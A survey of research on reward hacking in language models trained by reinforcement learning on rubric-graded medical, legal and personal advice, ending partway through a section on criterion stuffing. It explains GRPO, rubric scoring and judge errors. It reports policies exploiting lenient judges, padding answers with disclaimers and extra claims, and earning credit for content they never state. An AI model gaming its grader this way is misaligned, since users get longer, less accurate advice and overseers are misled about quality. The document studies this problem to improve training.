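# Reward hacking when language models are trained by reinforcement learning to give medical, legal and personal advice

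## How open-ended advice is graded and turned into a training reward

Reward hacking means raising a training score without improving, or even while worsening, the quality the score is meant to measure. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. With language models, the method first worked in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Developers have since extended it to medicine, law and personal matters, which are called non-verifiable domains because no program can check the answers. Instead, a second language model compares each answer with a written list of criteria and decides which ones it meets.

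People already ask chatbots such questions in large numbers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that over 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) cites usage figures from Anthropic and OpenAI in which legal work ranks among the most common professional uses.

### Training by score

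The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to each prompt. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. Something outside the policy then gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. Training updates the model's parameters to make the wording of high-scoring answers more probable and that of low-scoring answers less probable, then repeats the process with new prompts. The model gets no example answers to copy, so the reward is its only information about what counts as a good answer.

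Much of the work on medical advice uses one version of this procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. Earlier practice required a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict how well an answer would score. GRPO drops the second model and compares each answer with the others in its group. If the answers to one prompt earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the "advantage" of answer i is

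Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. As *OR Else* (2026) puts it in plain terms, a positive advantage marks an answer that scored above its group's mean and a negative one an answer that scored below. Suppose the policy answers a sum four times, once correctly (reward 1) and three times wrongly (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Two brakes limit the update: a cap on how much one step can change the probability of any word, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. With 64 answers per question, this training took DeepSeek's model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

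Two features of the formula matter a good deal when scores aren't just ones and zeros. First, it has no absolute standard. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on an answer's value relative to other answers to the same prompt, so the best of a bad group still gets a push upward. Second, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. If four answers score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the last one gets an advantage of about +1.73, the same as the only correct answer to the sum. A difference of 0.02, which might just be a judge's error, can therefore move the model as far as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

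### Why a program cannot check advice

For an arithmetic problem, the checker compares the final number with the answer key, and for code it runs tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It depends on the task having one answer, or one testable behaviour, that determines whether the response is correct.

A question about a persistent cough has no answer key. Two doctors can rank the possible causes differently and recommend different first steps, and both can give good advice. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Health-SCORE* that an expert-written reference answer used in training is only one example of a desirable response, and that several others may be just as valid. A program that graded answers by whether they matched the reference would mark those others wrong.

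The question also tends to leave out facts that the answer depends on, such as the person's other medicines or the state whose law applies. Borgohain and Mariathas measured how this affects agreement among human graders. In 60,896 physician verdicts on whether an answer met a given criterion, the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Compared with prompts that had no uncertainty, the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high when the prompt lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but no higher when medicine had no settled answer (1.01 times). Incomplete or ambiguous questions therefore seem to divide graders more than unsettled science does. Missing context still accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation is specific to individual cases and unexplained.

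Whether "wait a week and see" was good advice depends on what happens that week, but training requires a score before then. Usually there is no patient to follow up anyway. Liu and Liu (2025) note in *Dissecting HealthBench* that most conversations in the best-known medical test set are synthetic, and that they are too short to assess care over time.

Before developers turned to lists of criteria, they had two ways to grade advice that no program could mark right or wrong. They could train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, or ask a language model for one overall mark out of ten. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such reward models need many comparisons and tend to favor surface features like length and formatting. A single overall mark is easy to get, but it doesn't show which parts of the answer earned it.

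### What a rubric contains

A rubric is a list of weighted written criteria for scoring answers to one prompt. Most later medical work builds on HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It holds 5,000 conversations about health, each ending at the point where the model has to reply. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinConsensus* that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries, though Liu and Liu found that 85% of the conversations are in English. The conversations fall under seven themes, including emergency referrals, seeking missing context and responding under uncertainty.

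Each criterion in a HealthBench rubric is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed continues after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first sentence or two, 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor and 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The tested answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't tell the clinician to call for help, so it earned 7 points and lost 10.

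Presence criteria reward a response for containing something, and absence criteria reward it for avoiding a fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria are presence criteria and 22.5% are absence criteria.

Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. OpenAI built a separate subset of 3,671 conversations around these and labels it "Validated by 2+ Physicians". But physicians who accept a criterion can still disagree over whether an answer meets it. The verdicts that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, which had a 22.5% rate of disagreement, all concern these 34 criteria.

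In routine use, a language model called the judge grades the answers, and no physician reads them. The judge checks one criterion at a time and returns "met" or "not met". HealthBench's standard judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI defends using it on the grounds that it agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another, which is between 55% and 75% of the time.

### From verdicts to one number

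HealthBench combines the verdicts by additive aggregation: it scores each criterion separately and adds up the points.

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

When an answer commits a fault, the negative points for that fault are added to the numerator of the score, but never to the denominator. In an invented example, someone writes: "My father is 78 and takes warfarin. He fell this morning and hit his head. He seems fine apart from a headache. Can he have ibuprofen?" The model replies that he should take paracetamol instead, because ibuprofen adds to the bleeding risk of warfarin, a blood thinner. It explains that warfarin makes bleeding inside the skull more likely after a knock, even in someone who seems well, and tells the family to watch for vomiting, confusion or drowsiness. It adds that he can safely stay at home if none of these appear.

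| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to take him to an emergency department today | +10 | No | 0 |
| Explains that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding inside the skull even if he seems well | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Advises against ibuprofen | +6 | Yes | +6 |
| Lists warning signs such as vomiting, confusion or drowsiness | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Says he can safely stay at home if he has no symptoms | −8 | Yes | −8 |

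The points add up to 10, the positive points available are 28, and the score is 10/28, or 0.36.

GRPO compares answers within a group, so suppose the policy wrote three more. The first is identical to the original except that it leaves out the last sentence, about staying at home, and it scores 18/28, or 0.64. The second says only that ibuprofen is a bad idea and scores 0.21. The third sends the father to hospital at once, gives the reason and rules out ibuprofen, but lists no warning signs, and it scores 0.82. Starting with the original answer, the four advantages are −0.64, +0.56, −1.24 and +1.32. The hospital answer is reinforced most strongly, as it should be. The 0.64 answer is also reinforced, although it never sends the father to hospital. Without the hospital answer in the group, the 0.64 answer would have had the highest advantage, +1.34.

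Papers that say they use this formula apply it differently, and the differences matter for training. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official protocol, in which a single conversation can score below zero and every conversation has equal weight in the average. Akyürek and colleagues, who follow HealthBench's method, clip only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode clips each answer's score. This choice changes a model's leaderboard score somewhat. If a training reward also clipped each answer's score, the haemophilia answer (−3 out of 25, or −0.12) and an answer several times worse would both get zero, and GRPO would treat them the same.

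*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses another variant, which awards points for avoiding each fault in the negative criteria instead of deducting points for committing it. This raises scores, because models already avoid most of the listed faults. In the warfarin case, the total becomes 36 points and the first answer's score rises from 0.36 to 0.50. An empty reply, which scores zero under the original formula, gets 8 of the 36 points because it doesn't say that he can stay at home.

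### Rubrics as Rewards

HealthBench uses rubrics to test models, while Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used the same kind of rubric as a training reward. They gathered about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. Physicians could not write rubrics on that scale, so language models wrote them, working from a reference answer to each prompt. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, which average 7.5 criteria. Each criterion's label sets its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a "pitfall" to avoid. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, a cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) scored them, and the GRPO algorithm used the scores to update the model.

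A sample rubric illustrates the kind of grading used to train the model. It covers a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. One essential criterion is that the answer recommend about 150 milliequivalents. The others give points for applying the formula, showing the multiplication, explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit, interpreting the base deficit, and using the patient's weight and blood values. The dose is worth 5 of the 22 positive points printed with this example.

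Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the list into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results, much as in the warfarin case. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10, so the judge does any weighing itself. Implicit aggregation did better overall, but explicit aggregation is easier to inspect, and Gunjal and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner.

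In the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report that training with rubrics brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, over a policy trained on the judge's overall mark with no rubric. The advantage was small over a stronger baseline, in which the judge compared each answer with a reference answer. A second experiment trained policies on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 held-out conversations. Training on the overall mark alone led to a score of 23.9%. Adding a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and using model-written rubrics based on reference answers raised it to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% reached with physicians' own rubrics. Rubrics written without a reference answer led to only 32.0%. So about two thirds of the improvement from 23.9%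 to 35.9% came from giving the judge an expert-grade reference answer, and the rubrics added the rest.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the final HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain could reflect GPT-4o-mini's grading biases rather than better medical advice. The GPQA-Diamond result avoids this problem because the test has an answer key, but it covers multiple-choice science questions rather than open-ended medical advice.

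Gunjal and colleagues also trained models with parts of the rubric removed. Using only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, and removing the importance labels raised it from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing every pitfall criterion did not change the score, even though HealthBench deducts points for harm. The researchers think this is because a model asked to foresee mistakes writes vague warnings that rarely catch any.

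### The practice spreads

By mid-2026, reinforcement learning from rubrics was "increasingly becoming the default recipe" for open-ended tasks, according to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own comparison, one such run makes about a million calls to the judge, with 12,519 medical prompts, 16 answers to each and five passes through the data. The runs also partly address the worry about using the same judge for training and testing, because they used GPT-4o-mini for training and the stronger GPT-5.4 for testing. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 23.5% to 32.9% on HealthBench, while a newer model, Qwen3-8B, rose only from 39.6% to 41.4%.

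They also put the rubric into the prompt of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, which raised its score on a set of medical questions from 33% to 78%. The model had learned no new medicine, so a large share of the score, at least for small models, evidently depends on knowing what the grader will look for.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), Yang and colleagues at the health company Optum trained four sizes of Qwen3 on 4,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and tested them on the remaining 1,000. To avoid writing a rubric for every prompt, they grouped HealthBench criteria that express the same idea and had experts clean up the groups. This produced 29 reusable criteria, such as staying faithful to the laboratory values in the record. For each prompt, a language model picked the relevant criteria. The reward was the average of their scores, with +1 for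 each good behaviour, −1 for each bad one and 0 otherwise. They tested the results against physicians' original rubrics to avoid grading the models on the criteria used to train them. That test is only partly independent because the 29 criteria came from HealthBench, and they also used a second benchmark, originally in Chinese, with a different design.

Akyürek and colleagues at Scale AI built PRBench, a benchmark for legal and financial advice whose rubrics have the same form as those used in training. The 182 contributors included lawyers with a law degree and finance professionals with a relevant qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote 1,100 tasks, 500 of them legal, and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per task. Weights run from −10 to +10, in six bands from "critically detrimental" to "critically important". Some negative criteria are narrow, such as one that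 deducts points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. Independent experts who reviewed the rubrics agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. There was less agreement about whether an answer met a criterion. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.59 between two experts and 0.60 between the chosen judge model and the experts. In November 2025 the best models scored 0.37 on the harder legal tasks and 0.39 on the harder financial ones.

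### Proxy reward and reward hacking

Every score described so far is a proxy reward: training raises the score, and developers hope that quality rises with it. The worry that it may not is older than language models. Goodhart's law, an adage often quoted in this connection, holds that a measure loses its worth once people start aiming at it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the adage a curve. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so they let one large reward model play the part of the truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained policies against the imitations. The imitation's score kept climbing. The "true" score climbed too, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted it with

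R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, α governs the early gain and β the later loss. More training data for the imitation reduced the damage. A penalty on d did not improve the trade-off and worked much like stopping the training early.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the part of the curve where the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises. "Reward hacking" is broader and also covers the flat part, where the proxy reward keeps rising but the answers get no better. Gao and colleagues could see where the true reward started to fall because they had built the gold-standard model that defined it. Nobody has such a model for advice about a head injury or a lease, so a developer who watches a rubric score rise sees only the proxy reward and has to find another way to learn whether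 the advice is improving.

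## Judge mistakes and missing criteria

A rubric score can rise without the answers improving, either because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric is missing criteria, and these problems need different fixes. To tell them apart, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI had stronger models grade the same answers once with the rubric and once without it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026).

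The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something that matters. Suppose the model tells the man on warfarin who hit his head to "see a doctor if he gets worse", and the judge mistakenly counts this as sending him to an emergency department today. Now suppose the model does send him to hospital, but adds three pages of general advice that include a wrong dose of vitamin K. If no criterion covers padding or wrong doses, this answer gets full marks without any mistake by the judge. A better judge would catch the vague referral in the first answer, but would still give the second full marks.

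### Two training judges and a reference panel

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model that Gunjal and colleagues had used. Mahmoud and colleagues trained it with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, keeping all other settings the same.

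To pick the judges, the researchers had several models grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts per field. They compared the results with those of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose verdicts are never used as rewards. GPT-4o-mini, chosen as the weak judge, matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. Its mistakes were more often too generous than too strict. In medicine, 10.3% of its verdicts gave credit that the panel refused, and 6.8% refused credit that the panel gave. The strong judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, matched the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both fields.

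The label "weak" is relative, since GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in several of the medical experiments described so far. The training judge and the panel receive the same answer, rubric and grading instructions, so any difference between their scores comes from the judging.

### Counting undeserved credit

A rising reward mixes real improvement with undeserved credit. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject.

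exploitation rate = Σ (w × N × J) / Σ (w × N)

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. Here, w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge has newly credited the criterion and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel models mark it as unmet and 0 otherwise.

Here is an invented count for a single answer about the man on warfarin. The real calculation pools the criteria of 300 test prompts.

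| Criterion | Weight | Credited at previous checkpoint? | Credited now? | Panel models that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends him to an emergency department today | 10 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Explains the risk of bleeding inside the skull | 7 | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Advises against ibuprofen | 6 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Lists warning signs | 5 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Suggests another painkiller | 4 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |

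The explanation of bleeding risk is old credit, so it isn't counted. The other four criteria carry 25 points of new credit. All three panel models reject 10 of those points, so the rate is 10/25, or 40%. Two of the three also reject the warning signs, but credit counts as undeserved only if all three reject it. If a majority were enough, the rate would be 15/25, or 60%. This is why the paper calls its figures lower bounds.

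### What happened under each judge

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with versions of Qwen2.5 two and four times the size. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rate also began near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

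Because the rate is a share of new credit, it can climb when undeserved credit grows or when real gains dry up. The panel's own scores suggest that real gains did dry up. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. (The paper also proposes a warning sign, computed from the policy's own word probabilities, that needs no panel.)

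HealthBench gave a partly independent check, since physicians wrote its criteria and the policy never trained on them. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the weak-judge policy rose from 21.4% before training to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The strong-judge policy reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. Training with the weak judge therefore improved answers overall by this measure, but after step 200 it raised the reward while making answers slightly worse.

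Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run, regraded the policy every 20 steps on the hardest HealthBench conversations. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. Yang and colleagues argue that harsher marking by Claude can't explain this, because a fixed harshness would lower its whole curve by the same amount and could not make it turn down while the other rises. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might still change as the policy changes. In nearly all of the disagreements, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that Claude refused. The reverse never exceeded 3.1% of criteria.

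*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders, mostly in mathematics and code, and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. This may help explain how a judge who is right four times in five can do this much damage. In one of the studies, a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test after experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, against 76% with clean rewards. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and the success rate was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but when a certain kind of answer reliably triggers an error, the model can learn to give that kind of answer more often.

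### Three kinds of judge mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judge's and panel's explanations, then wrote one sentence on why the judge should not have given the credit. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into categories.

In the largest category, with 36.0% of cases, the judge marks a compound criterion as met when the response satisfies only part of it. For example, the criterion might be "gives the dose of paracetamol for the child's weight and the minimum gap between doses", and the model gives the dose but not the gap. The grading instructions require the judge to return "false" if any part is missing, unless the criterion only offers examples.

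In another 34.6% of cases, the judge credits the answer with something it doesn't state. For example, a criterion might require telling someone not to drive after a first seizure. The answer says only to "take things carefully until you have seen a neurologist", and the judge reasons that being careful includes not driving, though a reader who needs the car for work may not infer that. This category also covers answers that make a recommendation but omit the explanation the criterion requires.

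The remaining 29.4% are loose matches. For example, one criterion calls for a ferritin test, which measures iron stores, and the answer suggests a full blood count to look into anaemia. A doctor might order either blood test for tiredness, but they measure different things. Most of these cases are even looser, and the judge checks only that the answer is on the right topic.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes come from checking rubrics rather than from a particular model's blind spots. They may be right, but a single model described all the cases and was instructed to leave out any medical content, which could make the proportions look more alike than they are.

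In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether a judge needs the required content to give credit. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met that criterion, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, only 11 and 25 points higher. If some of the original credit was undeserved, those answers had nothing to delete, and the first two figures overstate how often a judge overlooks a deletion. Even in those cases, the judge gave credit for content that was missing.

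In one reported case, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, but the judge marks the question about location as asked.

Under GRPO, one such verdict can make training reinforce the wrong answer. Suppose four answers to the stent question deserve 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, and the judge gives the last one an extra 0.20 for the question it never asked. That answer now has the highest score, 0.65, and the group's mean rises from 0.525 to 0.575. Training then makes the worst answer more likely. It also makes the 0.55 answer less likely, because its unchanged score was above the old mean but is below the new one.

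### A correct judge and a worse answer

The strong judge avoids most of these mistakes, so the medical run with that judge shows what problems remain when a judge applies the rubric fairly well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final checkpoint with the base model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't.

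The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers cover more but are worse in nearly every other respect. Each of the three judges separately found this pattern. Safety barely changed, which matters for medical advice, and conciseness fell by far the most.

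The instructions to the rubric-free judges were not neutral, and different instructions could have produced a smaller reversal. The judges had to count false claims and score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a defensible standard for medical advice, but it penalizes exactly what the trained model does.

The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench's prompts. The rubric-free judges preferred the base model on 57% of the prompts where both comparisons had a winner, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The trained model's answers were 1.7 times as long as the base model's, compared with 2.8 times on RubricHub's prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues see the milder result as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the type of question seems a more likely explanation. The policy had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in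 both cases, and the rubric-free judges saw no rubric.

Judge mistakes and missing criteria are also not fully separate problems. GPT-5.4's overall rating of the policy, given without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points in the weak-judge medical run and by 0.95 in the strong-judge run. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. A better judge therefore removes more than half of the decline, even on a measure that does not use the rubric. But even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with its base model.

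### What the rubrics pay for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the remaining decline comes from what the criteria cover. They had a language model sort 12,956 RubricHub criteria, and found that criteria that check whether something is present carry 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether something is absent carry 8.6%. About half of the weight goes to criteria that require one specific statement, such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy.

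The imbalance arises because someone writing a rubric can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way in which an answer might be wrong, misleading or bloated. Each extra paragraph therefore gives the policy another chance to meet a presence criterion, at almost no risk. Over the strong-judge medical run, the share of presence criteria met (by weight) rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was on criteria that call for a safety disclaimer, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can add to any answer without medical knowledge. The share of these criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

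Average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When answers to the same prompt met more presence criteria as training went on, they also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). For absence criteria, the correlation with length was zero. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with presence criteria (−0.01), which suggests that the trained model makes more errors mainly because it makes more claims, not because each claim is more likely to be false. The rubric-free judges' scale for factual correctness is based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. A long answer therefore scores worse than a short one with the same error rate. This may well be the right way to score medical advice, since one wrong dose can harm a patient even if the rest of the answer is correct.

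The paper acknowledges that all of this evidence is correlational. Presence criteria, length and false claims rise together, but this doesn't show that the balance of the rubric causes the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this by changing the weights or adding criteria against the faults that appear.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran both experiments. They trained the same policy on the same medical prompts with a newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had GPT-5.4 compare its answers with the base model's using the same rubric-free instructions. After ordinary rubric training, the policy won 3.1% of comparisons, and its answers had grown from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. In one example, a person asks whether allergies cause coughing. The trained model answers, wishes the reader well, signs off as "Qwen", and then starts again under a new heading. It does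 this several times and recommends the same three antihistamines four times.

Raising the weights of the absence criteria brought the win rate only to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct, brought it to 4.3%. On HealthBench prompts the general criteria did better, with 18.5% against 7.1% for ordinary training, while the higher weights did slightly worse. The ratio of 90.2% to 8.6% therefore can't be the whole explanation, or changing it should have helped more. The absence criteria in these rubrics may cover too few of the faults that matter, so raising their weights would have little effect.

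The general criteria cover the right faults, but they depend on a judge that can recognise them. Ryu and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts on 40 answers from the base model with the majority verdict of three frontier models. The correlation was 0.70 on whether a sentence was true, but only 0.53 on whether it was necessary. If judges have trouble telling padding from substance, a criterion against padding will be subject to the judge mistakes described above. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a rival explanation, attributing the problem more to adding up separate criteria than to the criteria themselves.

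### How far to trust the reference models

Every finding in this section that a judge was wrong, or that an answer was worse, relies on other language models. Mahmoud and colleagues did, however, compare their panel with medical experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria as passed or failed. They measured agreement using macro-F1, which averages a model's accuracy scores for passes and for fails so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100, which is in the range of agreement between human graders and supports using the panel.

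The same comparison also casts doubt on the panel as a reference. Measured against the experts' verdicts, GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2, level with the panel that was supposed to correct it. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored only about four points lower, at 76.3. The rise from 39% to 65% under the weak judge is large enough that some error in the panel would not erase it. But some of the 15% to 21% that remains under the strong judge may be cases where the judge was right and the panel was wrong.

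Requiring three models from three companies to agree protects against a mistake that only one of them makes, but less well against shared mistakes, which seem to be common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges from several makers with human labels on 5,003 verdicts, some of them about HealthBench answers. On criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. When one judge, a classifier called Jev, was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if their mistakes were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges are worth about two independent votes. If the panel shares some of the training judge's mistakes, the exploitation rate doesn't count them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable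 LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that in general chat training, a policy can learn answers that mislead judges stronger than the one used in training, so a high score from a frontier model isn't proof of quality.

Another problem with rubric-free comparison is that no list of criteria holds the judges to one standard. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared a trained Qwen3-4B with its base model. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the base model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. In medicine, both preferred the base model more often, in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs respectively.

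Those medical figures are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, which helps with another weakness of the original experiment. Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run per setting, so their error bars measure how much the results depend on the choice of test prompts, but not how much they would vary between training runs. With three runs, a different policy and a different training judge, the medical reversal appeared again, though DeepSeek's figure of 65.7% had a spread of 13 points.

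## Collecting easy criteria while missing the main decision

An answer can get the most important decision in a case wrong and still score well by earning points on other criteria, even if the rubric lists that decision and the judge applies every criterion correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes to this problem much of the damage that rubric training does to medical advice. The result is criterion stuffing, in which the model mentions items from the rubric to collect credit without using them to reach good advice. Points can offset each other this way because the verdicts are combined in a weighted sum, which is still the default method according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

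### Two answers about a headache

In an invented example, someone writes: "An hour ago I suddenly got the worst headache of my life, and my neck is stiff. What should I do?" These symptoms can mean bleeding around the brain, so the main decision is whether to go to hospital now.

In two sentences, Answer A tells the person to go to an emergency department at once and explains why. Answer B runs to several pages. It lists bleeding and migraine among many possible causes, mentions a CT scan, suggests water and a dark room, and recommends seeing a doctor if the headache lasts a week.

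| Group | Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Sends the person to an emergency department now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Emergency | Explains that bleeding around the brain is possible | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Home care | Advises against aspirin and ibuprofen for now | 5 | No | No |
| Home care | Suggests drinking water | 3 | No | Yes |
| Home care | Suggests resting in a dark room | 3 | No | Yes |
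| Background | Mentions migraine | 4 | No | Yes |
| Background | Mentions a CT scan | 4 | No | Yes |

Under a weighted sum, A scores 16 of 35 points (0.46) and B scores 20 (0.57). B loses 10 points by not sending the person to hospital, but recovers 3 of them just by reminding the person to drink water.

Now suppose a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. A completes the emergency group and keeps its 16 points. B completes only the background group, so it gets 8 points, a score of 0.23. The better answer now scores higher, although the criteria and their weights are the same.

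### Higher coverage, worse decisions

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B three times each, for 300 steps, on RubricHub's medical prompts, which have around 30 criteria each. The reward was the weighted sum of verdicts from Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model.

The evaluation used two sets of HealthBench criteria, neither of which was used in training. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Papers usually report this score, and its rubrics resemble the ones used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which measure whether the policy makes the right decision for the person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

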